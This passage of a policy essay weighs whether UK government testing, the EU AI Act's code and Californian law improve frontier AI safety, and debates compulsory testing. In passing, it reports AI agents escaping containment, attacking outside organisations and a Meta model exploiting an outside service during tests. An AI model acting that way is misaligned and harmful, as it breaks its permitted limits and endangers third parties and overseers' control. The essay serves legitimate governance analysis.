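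The manipulation section in OpenAI's 2026 framework is more likely to result from the Code than from the Californian law. The Code requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation, while Anthropic's description of its framework for complying with the Californian law covers hacking, weapons, sabotage and loss of control but not manipulation. This evidence is imperfect, because OpenAI had covered persuasion in 2023, before the Code or the law existed. A new section is also better evidence of an effect on OpenAI's paperwork than on the safety of its models.

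### Publishing a framework and improving it

Twenty companies eventually signed the Seoul commitments. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight that had not published the framework they promised, including all three Chinese signatories. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six of them as having published nothing, and notes that IBM had only summarised its existing practices and that Samsung had published a framework for AI on devices.

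Mistral is one of the six, and it has signed the Code. If it makes a systemic-risk model, it now has to write a Framework for the AI Office. EU law would then have produced something that a voluntary promise had not. But the full document would be confidential, so the public record could look the same as if the company had done nothing.

The safety frameworks that 12 companies did publish reflect poorly on the voluntary approach. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored them on 65 criteria taken largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the companies could have scored much higher by using known methods.

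These scores, from four months after the EU duties began in August 2025, are not evidence that the duties had failed. The frameworks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had at the time predated them, and the study did not cover the confidential versions that signatories send to the AI Office. It also measured companies' written commitments, which may differ from what they do.

Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification. By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. It found that the frameworks sometimes still lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear rules on who makes decisions. Fuller frameworks are therefore weak evidence of greater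 safety.

Backsliding is just as hard to interpret. Suppose a company weakens a promise while AISI is testing its models and the EU duties apply. Both arrangements may have failed, or the company might have weakened the promise much further without them. Anthropic made a related argument for SB 53, which it said would prevent companies from quietly abandoning commitments they already followed. If that is right, the law's main effect is to stop a decline. Comparing companies before and after the law would then show no change and could wrongly suggest that it had no effect.

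### American rules as rival causes

The formula needs at least two more variables, one for testing by the US government and one for Californian law. Together with UK testing and the EU code, these make four yes-or-no conditions, which can combine in 16 ways. Since January 2026, all four have probably applied to nearly every major model from Anthropic and OpenAI, so nearly all of these models fall under the same combination.

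SB 53 overlaps heavily with the Code. Stelling and colleagues note that it allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. The EU's maximum is much higher, but California could enforce SB 53 from January 2026, seven months before the AI Office could fine anyone, so SB 53 was arguably the more immediate legal threat during that period. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) adds that developers must send California quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and lists New York's RAISE Act among the laws that require private reports to regulators.

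From August to December 2025, the EU duties applied and SB 53 did not. In principle, a change in that period could be due to the EU and not to California. But California enacted SB 53 less than two months into the period, which gave companies a known date to prepare for.

The effect of either regime is even harder to isolate after August 2026, when the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finalised its voluntary testing framework that month without publishing it. Companies were also dealing with the discovery that their agents had attacked outside organisations. A developer that tightened its safeguards in September could have been responding to the AI Office's new powers, the American framework or the attacks. Outsiders cannot check whether the American framework includes the same measures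 as the Code.

### How unevenly companies keep voluntary promises

Before AISI existed, the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, on subjects such as outside testing, security and public reporting. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September and Apple in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and assesses each company on them, using public evidence up to the end of 2024. The EU duties did not yet apply then, so the results are a rough baseline for what companies do without them.

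The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80% and Google 77%, while Apple scored 13%. The companies scored especially low on protecting their model weights from theft, with an average of 17% in one part of the study and 23% in another. The difference comes entirely from whether Palantir is given zero or full marks. In either case, most companies published no evidence that they had kept this promise.

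A high score does not always mean that a promise changed a company's behaviour. All 16 companies reported on their models' capabilities, but Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces, since a company has a commercial reason to describe what its models can do. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, although several of them did not make models that produce either.

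A low score can be misleading too. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with governments, based on their agreements with the American institute that became CAISI. Google did not earn it, although Google DeepMind dates its work with AISI to November 2023. Google may have been keeping the promise without documenting it in a way the researchers could count.

The study is still good evidence that voluntary arrangements affect companies unevenly, or at least attract very different ones. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the gap existed before anyone signed, and companies that work with AISI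 or signed the Code could easily have differed from others beforehand too.

Such large differences between companies also make small comparisons almost useless. The scores had a standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread, of 19.5 points. Suppose a researcher used a similar score to compare Anthropic, OpenAI and Google with Meta and xAI. The standard error, the typical size of a chance difference between two groups of three and two companies, would be

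19.5 × √(1/3 + 1/2) ≈ 18 points

The gap would have to exceed about 35 points, or more with so few companies, before chance became an unlikely explanation. Leading developers resemble each other more than the full 16 do, so the threshold may be lower. But this comparison would probably miss the effect of a rule that improved safety by 10 points, even though such a rule would be well worth having.

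Wang and colleagues conclude that "little evidence exists" on the relative strengths of voluntary and mandatory approaches, because so many of the policies are new. They recommend that companies report publicly what they did about each promise, partly to clarify whether the companies would have done the same without it. Companies know more about this than anyone else, but they also have an interest in the answer.

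### Meta and xAI

Meta seems the best company to compare with OpenAI, because it refused to sign the Code and there is no firm evidence that it gives AISI early access. The comparison could at best measure the combined effect of AISI's access and of signing the Code. It could not measure the effect of EU law, because the AI Act applies to both companies.

The companies also differ in ways that matter for safety. Meta has released the weights of many of its models, and a developer cannot monitor how people use a copy running on their own computers. If Meta's models turned out to be easier to misuse, that could be due to its business model rather than either regime. The German public-sector study had a similar problem with different kinds of product.

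xAI is even less suitable. As Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported, it signed up to the Code's safety chapter, so for the risks that AISI tests it has accepted the same commitments as Anthropic. It also has a testing deal with the US government.

Both companies chose their positions, which biases any comparison. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. A company with good safeguards can get those benefits with less effort than a careless one, because it already does much of what the Code requires. Signatories could then look safer than other companies even if signing had changed nothing. The bias could also go in the opposite direction, if a company signed because it expected trouble with regulators and wanted the protection.

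Meta and xAI both published fuller frameworks shortly before the 2026 deadlines, as did the three companies that work with AISI. The Act and SB 53, which cover all five companies, could explain this, but a general trend could explain it equally well. It does suggest that a company can improve its published framework without AISI's testing.

### Comparisons over time

In spring 2024 there were no EU duties and AISI was just starting. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of four leading developers had not yet given AISI the pre-release access they had promised. The fourth was probably Google DeepMind, based on its own account of when its testing began. So for a short time, one company may have had UK testing while three similar ones did not.

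This would have been a good time to measure the effect of UK testing alone, but nobody is known to have measured the four companies' safeguards in the same way before and after. AISI was a few months old, and both its methods and the models were far weaker than they are now, so even a clear result from 2024 might not apply to agents that can break into a company's network.

Comparing products released before and after the EU duties began to apply does not isolate the law's effect either. OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, just before the duties began, and GPT-5 in August, just after. AISI worked on the safeguards of both, so only the law had changed, not the company or the testers. But OpenAI had known the date for about a year and had no reason to build weak safeguards for July and stronger ones for August. The work on both products was also one continuous campaign, so a fix made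 for the first could carry over to the second. And because the AI Office could not fine anyone until 2026, finding no change in August 2025 would not show that the law had no effect later.

### The models withheld in September 2026

Anthropic's withheld models come closest to a natural experiment, in which an event separates similar cases roughly as a researcher would in a trial. AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before its launch but got Mythos 5.2 two months later. Anthropic developed both models and was subject to the EU duties throughout. The White House's request had little to do with how safe each model was, which removes part of the problem of companies choosing for themselves.

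Even this comparison fails, mainly because American testers reportedly still had Mythos 5.1 before its launch. If the model's safeguards were as good as its successor's, the reason could be that AISI's testing adds little or that the Americans found the same flaws. According to The Next Web, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argued at the time that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. If he is right, American testing could replace only part of AISI's work, and outsiders don't know which part.

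AISI had also been testing Mythos 5 in July, and Anthropic could apply those findings to Mythos 5.1. The comparison would therefore show the effect of missing one round of tests, which is probably much smaller than the effect of AISI never having existed. Even with normal access, AISI could not have fully tested Mythos 5.1, because its own incident had led it to pause its riskiest cyber tests until October.

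European pressure was changing in the same weeks. The AI Office had sent its first formal requests on 24 August, eight days before Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1. If Anthropic was among the recipients, it had a new reason to be careful just as AISI's scrutiny stopped. A gain from the requests could have hidden any loss from the missing tests.

There are also very few models to compare, with two clear cases from Anthropic and two possible ones from OpenAI. Each differed from its predecessor in ability as well as in testing, and there is no public count of the flaws that remained in any of them at release. The interruption was short, and companies that expected AISI to return had little reason to relax their safeguards.

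### What a documented fix can prove

A different approach is to follow a single flaw. Suppose AISI sends a developer a dated report of an attack, the developer confirms that it did not know of the weakness and changes the relevant safeguard, and AISI then finds that the attack no longer works. This would be strong evidence that the report caused the repair, because a general trend towards safer models would not explain why engineers changed that particular component that week.

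The public accounts from OpenAI and Anthropic contain only parts of such chains. Charnock and colleagues, who draw on those accounts, treat AISI and CAISI jointly. This is good evidence that government testing led to repairs, but weaker evidence for the British share of them.

Even a complete chain doesn't show whether someone else would have found the flaw. In the invented example, if AISI's reports led to 30 of the first 60 fixes, but the company's own staff or American testers would have found 20 of those flaws before release anyway, UK testing added only 10 fixes. A developer could estimate how many flaws others would have found by recording when two teams report the same flaw independently. But it would have to let both teams finish testing before repairing anything, which would be hard to justify if a flaw was dangerous.

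The number of repairs could also understate AISI's effect. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which employees tended to work better when they expected an audit. A developer that expects AISI's red team to test its model may look harder for flaws beforehand, and nobody would credit AISI with the resulting repairs. Developers can also use AISI's published methods without sending it a model.

A chain also does not establish why the company acted. The engineers learned of the flaw from AISI's report, but they may have repaired it quickly because the company would soon have to describe its safeguards to the AI Office. In that case, the information came from Britain and some of the motivation came from the EU, which is the same interaction as in the invented example.

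Published chains are unlikely to be a fair sample either. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use confidential information. A company is more likely to publicise a flaw it fixed in a day than one it decided to leave. The paper also warns that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their systems. A successful retest before launch is therefore weak evidence that the safeguard still works a few months later.

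No public chain of this kind exists for the AI Office. The Office presumably has dated requests, the companies' replies and successive versions of their Model Reports, so its officials could check whether a company changed a safeguard after they asked about it. They would still have to rule out AISI, CAISI and the company's own engineers as the reason for the change.

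## The argument over making testing compulsory

Nobody can measure how much safer AISI's testing has made AI models, but British politicians have to decide whether to keep it voluntary. On 18 November 2026 a House of Commons committee listed ten gaps in the country's approach to AI safety, including the lack of legal powers to access models. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty to have models independently tested before release.

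A law on compulsory testing could require developers to hand over their models for testing, require them also to wait for the results before releasing them, or let officials block the release. Even under the mildest version, someone would have to penalise developers that refuse, and much of the dispute is over whether AISI should do so.

### The case for a legal duty

Calls for compulsory testing long predate the interruption of AISI's access in September 2026. In February 2024, a House of Lords committee called for mandatory safety tests for high-risk models, according to SCL, an association for technology lawyers. The committee also thought that fears of human extinction were exaggerated, so support for compulsory testing does not depend on expecting a catastrophe. Three months later, the Ada Lovelace Institute called for new statutory powers to replace the voluntary approach. The campaign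 group ControlAI goes further and wants AISI to become an independent regulator that can enforce safety standards.

The fullest recent case is in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The committee, chaired by the Labour MP Liam Byrne, has Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members. The report praises AISI's work but points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access, disclosure of incidents, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety. It suggests that Britain may need a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, alongside narrower laws and an international convention.

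The first of these concerns came true in autumn 2026, when AISI lost early access to several models and ministers had no British law they could use to get it back. A legal duty could also settle matters that the published agreements leave open, such as the minimum time for testing.

The voluntary system also leaves out companies that have not volunteered. eWEEK reports that Meta disclosed an incident of its own on 6 August. After a configuration error in tests by the security firm Irregular, one of Meta's models had reached the internet and exploited a weakness in an outside service. There is no firm evidence that AISI gets early access to Meta's models, whereas a legal duty would cover Meta along with other developers. But the incident happened during testing, so a duty that applied only shortly before release might have come too late to prevent it.

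The main weakness in the case for compulsory testing is that the September interruption began with a request from the White House. Under a British testing law, Anthropic would have had to choose between obeying that law and doing what its own government wanted, and it might well have sided with its government.

A duty to test might also have failed to cover Mythos 5.1, the model that started the dispute. Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Such a law would have covered Claude Opus 5.5, which AISI also missed and which Anthropic released generally. But Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to certain American organisations, so the law would have reached it only by treating it as the same model as Fable 5.1, its public version. As eWEEK points out, a testing law would also have to specify whether it covered only the underlying model or also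 an agent with tools, network access and permission to run commands.

### The case for keeping AISI out of regulation

The argument against compulsory testing is that developers show AISI more because it cannot punish them. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint paper that drew on people from industry, universities and civil society, presents an influential version of this argument. It recommends establishing AISI in law as an independent technical body with limited political control, but not making it a regulator, because that would undermine the trust on which its work with companies depends.

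The paper bases its proposal on the National Data Guardian, an independent British post that issues guidance on health data. The Information Commissioner's Office holds the regulatory powers in that field. AISI could similarly test models and advise, while another body enforced the law.

The Tony Blair Institute's paper supports binding duties on well-resourced developers to manage and report risks, and accepts that Britain may eventually need a new regulator for advanced AI. The institute was therefore not arguing against legislation, and someone could accept all of the paper's arguments and still want a legal duty to submit models for testing.

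The best evidence for the trust argument is what OpenAI and Anthropic gave AISI in 2025, including models without the usual safeguards and details of how their defences worked. A company could probably meet a legal duty to allow testing while sharing far less. A law can require adequate access, but it is hard to write one that makes engineers explain where they think their system is weak.

The events of spring 2026 do not clearly show that developers are less willing to share models with a regulator. AISI had Mythos Preview while the AI Office, a regulator, was still asking for it, but AISI's longer record could explain that. In May, OpenAI also offered the Commission a restricted hacking model, even though the Commission would soon be able to punish the company.

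The September interruption weakens the trust argument as well as the case for compulsory testing. AISI had by then spent almost three years building relationships with these companies, and Anthropic still withheld its models.

The government has also moved away from the Tony Blair Institute's plan. The paper warned against defining AISI's role only in terms of national security, and five months later ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute. In July 2026 they moved it to the Cabinet Office, which makes its findings easier for ministers to use but makes the institute harder to present as independent of them. When the paper came out, the government was drafting a bill expected to make AISI an arm's-length body and to make companies' voluntary promises binding. More than two years later, Byrne's committee found that Britain still had no legislative framework for the safety of advanced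 AI.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest making AISI less dependent on early access. AISI could help set requirements for private British testing firms, which the national accreditation service would certify, and do more research on problems such as tracing the actions of AI agents. This would give AISI useful work that no developer could interrupt. That work would not replace tests like Zero Energy, where AISI needed OpenAI's safeguards off to learn what the model could do.

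### What ministers have said since the summer

In August, eWEEK reported that Narayan, the AI minister, had not ruled out legislation. The report relied on evidence he gave to Parliament in July, before the summer's incidents and the loss of access. His position was not much firmer afterwards. In a letter to Byrne on 23 September, while the White House request was in force, Narayan (2026) wrote that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

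Narayan also began to put more weight on other measures. Stan (2026), in *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*, reported his view that testing was not enough. In October he prepared a speech warning that AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves, according to Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*. But the legal changes Butcher expected him to announce would require companies that run critical national infrastructure to report more AI-related security breaches, and would not oblige developers to submit models for testing. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described a government struggling to agree on how far its rules should go.

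Reynolds was much firmer in December. He told the BBC that a country that legislated could find it had "lost access to the frontier models", and that no country could pass such a law on its own. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, also describes officials' fear, first reported by the Guardian, that creating a new regulator could end AISI's early access to American models. If the officials are right, the Tony Blair Institute's separation of tester and enforcer might not protect AISI either.

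The fear that a testing law could reduce Britain's access to AI models is reasonable, since the US government cut off foreign users' access to Anthropic's strongest models in June and interfered with AISI's access in September. But Britain had no testing law either time, so avoiding regulation did not protect it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also continue to sell their models in the EU despite the AI Act. However, the EU is a much larger market, so companies may accept rules there that they would not accept for Britain alone.

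California passed its own law on advanced AI in 2025, so the claim that no single country could do so seems too strong. But several leading developers are based in California and cannot easily avoid its laws. Britain has less influence over them than either California or the EU.

It is also unclear whether Reynolds has settled the question. AISI belongs to the Cabinet Office, not his department. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to agree common safeguards through Britain's 2027 G20 presidency, in a proposed Manchester Compact. Burnham has left open the option of introducing protections at home before those talks finish. AISI hopes the voluntary practices it is developing with companies will later inform formal technical standards, so some of those practices might eventually become requirements.

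The day before Reynolds spoke, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, called for independent testing before release to become an established requirement, as safety checks are in aviation and medicine. An international agreement could achieve that without the purely British law that Reynolds opposes. Metreweli also compared AISI's annual funding of £80 million with worldwide AI spending of more than £2 trillion. A duty on every developer would add to AISI's workload and, without more staff, could leave less time to test each model. The Tony Blair Institute saw a strong case for exploring industry contributions to the cost of testing, which are normal in other regulated sectors.

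### How hard the EU should push

In the EU the developers' duties are already law, and the dispute is over how soon to penalise those who break them. In July 2026 researchers and civil-society groups wrote to the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, and to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge. Soares reports that the signatories argued that the credibility of the whole system depended on using penalties "in appropriate circumstances". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI suggested starting with cyber risks, but warned against neglecting biological risks and loss of control merely because neither had yet produced a visible warning.

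A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office intended to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with developers. Von der Leyen took a similar position in September, after the first formal requests for information. She said she would invite the main AI companies to discuss how the EU could support their own efforts to "pace the frontier", and called for international work on testing (The News International, *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks*, 2026).

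The AI Office's dealings with OpenAI and Anthropic partly support the letter. The companies' voluntary documents reportedly fell short of what officials needed, so friendly contact alone had not been enough. But the Office then used its formal powers without first fining anyone, and in November it was still asking follow-up questions. A fine imposed before officials had the facts might be overturned in court. The first six months, which Touzet expected to set the tone, end in early February 2027, so the Commission still has some time to act before then.

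Pressure from the United States makes penalties riskier for the EU. In 2026 the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large online platforms. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Fines under the AI Act would often fall on American companies too. This pressure could be one reason the Commission prefers dialogue, but the AI Office's small staff and the novelty of the rules are also plausible reasons. The Google case shows that the Commission will sometimes fine an American company despite the criticism.

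### Hungary's proposal to put officials inside the laboratories

Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies that build the most advanced models. The best argument for this is the OpenAI incident of July 2026, which involved a research model that was not on sale. Under the Code, the AI Office does not have to see a company's Model Report until the day the model is released. Officials working inside the company might have noticed the weak containment before an agent got out.

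At least one developer has accepted part of the idea. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedded outside evaluators, a few days after it had withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI. The commitment was voluntary and did not give the EU a right to choose the evaluators.

The AI Act would probably not support the Hungarian plan as it stands. Article 92 covers evaluating a model, which is different from keeping staff permanently in a company's offices. Lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers research models. The EU would therefore need either the developers' consent or a new law. With consent, the teams would work much as AISI did with Anthropic in 2025, when the two were in daily contact, and the arrangement would be equally vulnerable if the company or the US government changed its mind. Officials who spent months beside a company's engineers might also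 find it harder to recommend a fine.

Hungary has also been pressing for wider action. On 1 December its science and technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, said the EU should act as one and seek an international agreement on safe AI development (Ancsy, 2026, *Tanács Zoltán*). An agreement that included the United States would remove the most obvious obstacle to putting European officials in American laboratories. But Trump has argued that American developers should largely police themselves, so such an agreement looks unlikely soon.

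### Whether the two arrangements complement each other

An attractive answer to both disputes is to combine British testing with the EU's legal powers. AISI could find a dangerous flaw, and the AI Office could make the developer deal with it. The Oxford brief of March 2025 suggested a modest version, in which developers would use AISI's evaluations to help show compliance with EU law.

AISI's findings can already reach the EU's AI Office through the companies whose models it tests, without a formal agreement between AISI and Brussels. The Code requires a signatory's Model Report to include any available reports from outside evaluators. If AISI tests a signatory's model before release and sends the company a report, the AI Office should therefore receive the findings by the time the full Model Report is due. Officials could then ask the company what it had done about them.

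Even without this step, AI Office officials can read AISI's published results and the system cards that discuss its tests. OpenAI listed its work with AISI in its July 2026 account of its compliance in Europe, so it evidently thinks the work is relevant there.

It is harder to establish whether a signatory has formally counted an AISI test as its outside evaluation, because the Model Reports are confidential. Even if AISI qualifies as an evaluator, it chooses its own tests, so a company might still need other tests to cover the risks AISI left out. The AI Office's planned scoring system for evaluators should clarify how much weight an AISI test carries.

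EU law also limits what the AI Office can do with AISI's evidence. A result like Zero Energy could lead officials to begin an evaluation, but it probably could not replace the evaluation that Article 93 requires before the Commission requests safeguards against a systemic risk. However good AISI's work is, the AI Office therefore needs staff or hired outside experts who can test models.

The two arrangements can also fail at the same time. When AISI lost access to Mythos 5.1, any EU official who had been relying on AISI's tests lost them too. The Commission could in principle have demanded access to the model under Article 92 of the AI Act, if the Act covered a model that Anthropic was offering only to American organisations.

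Relying on the EU would spare British ministers a confrontation with Washington, and people in Britain would usually benefit from any repair the AI Office demanded. But Britain has no vote on which cases the Commission takes up. If AISI found a flaw that a developer refused to fix and the Commission chose not to act, British ministers would still have no power to require a repair.
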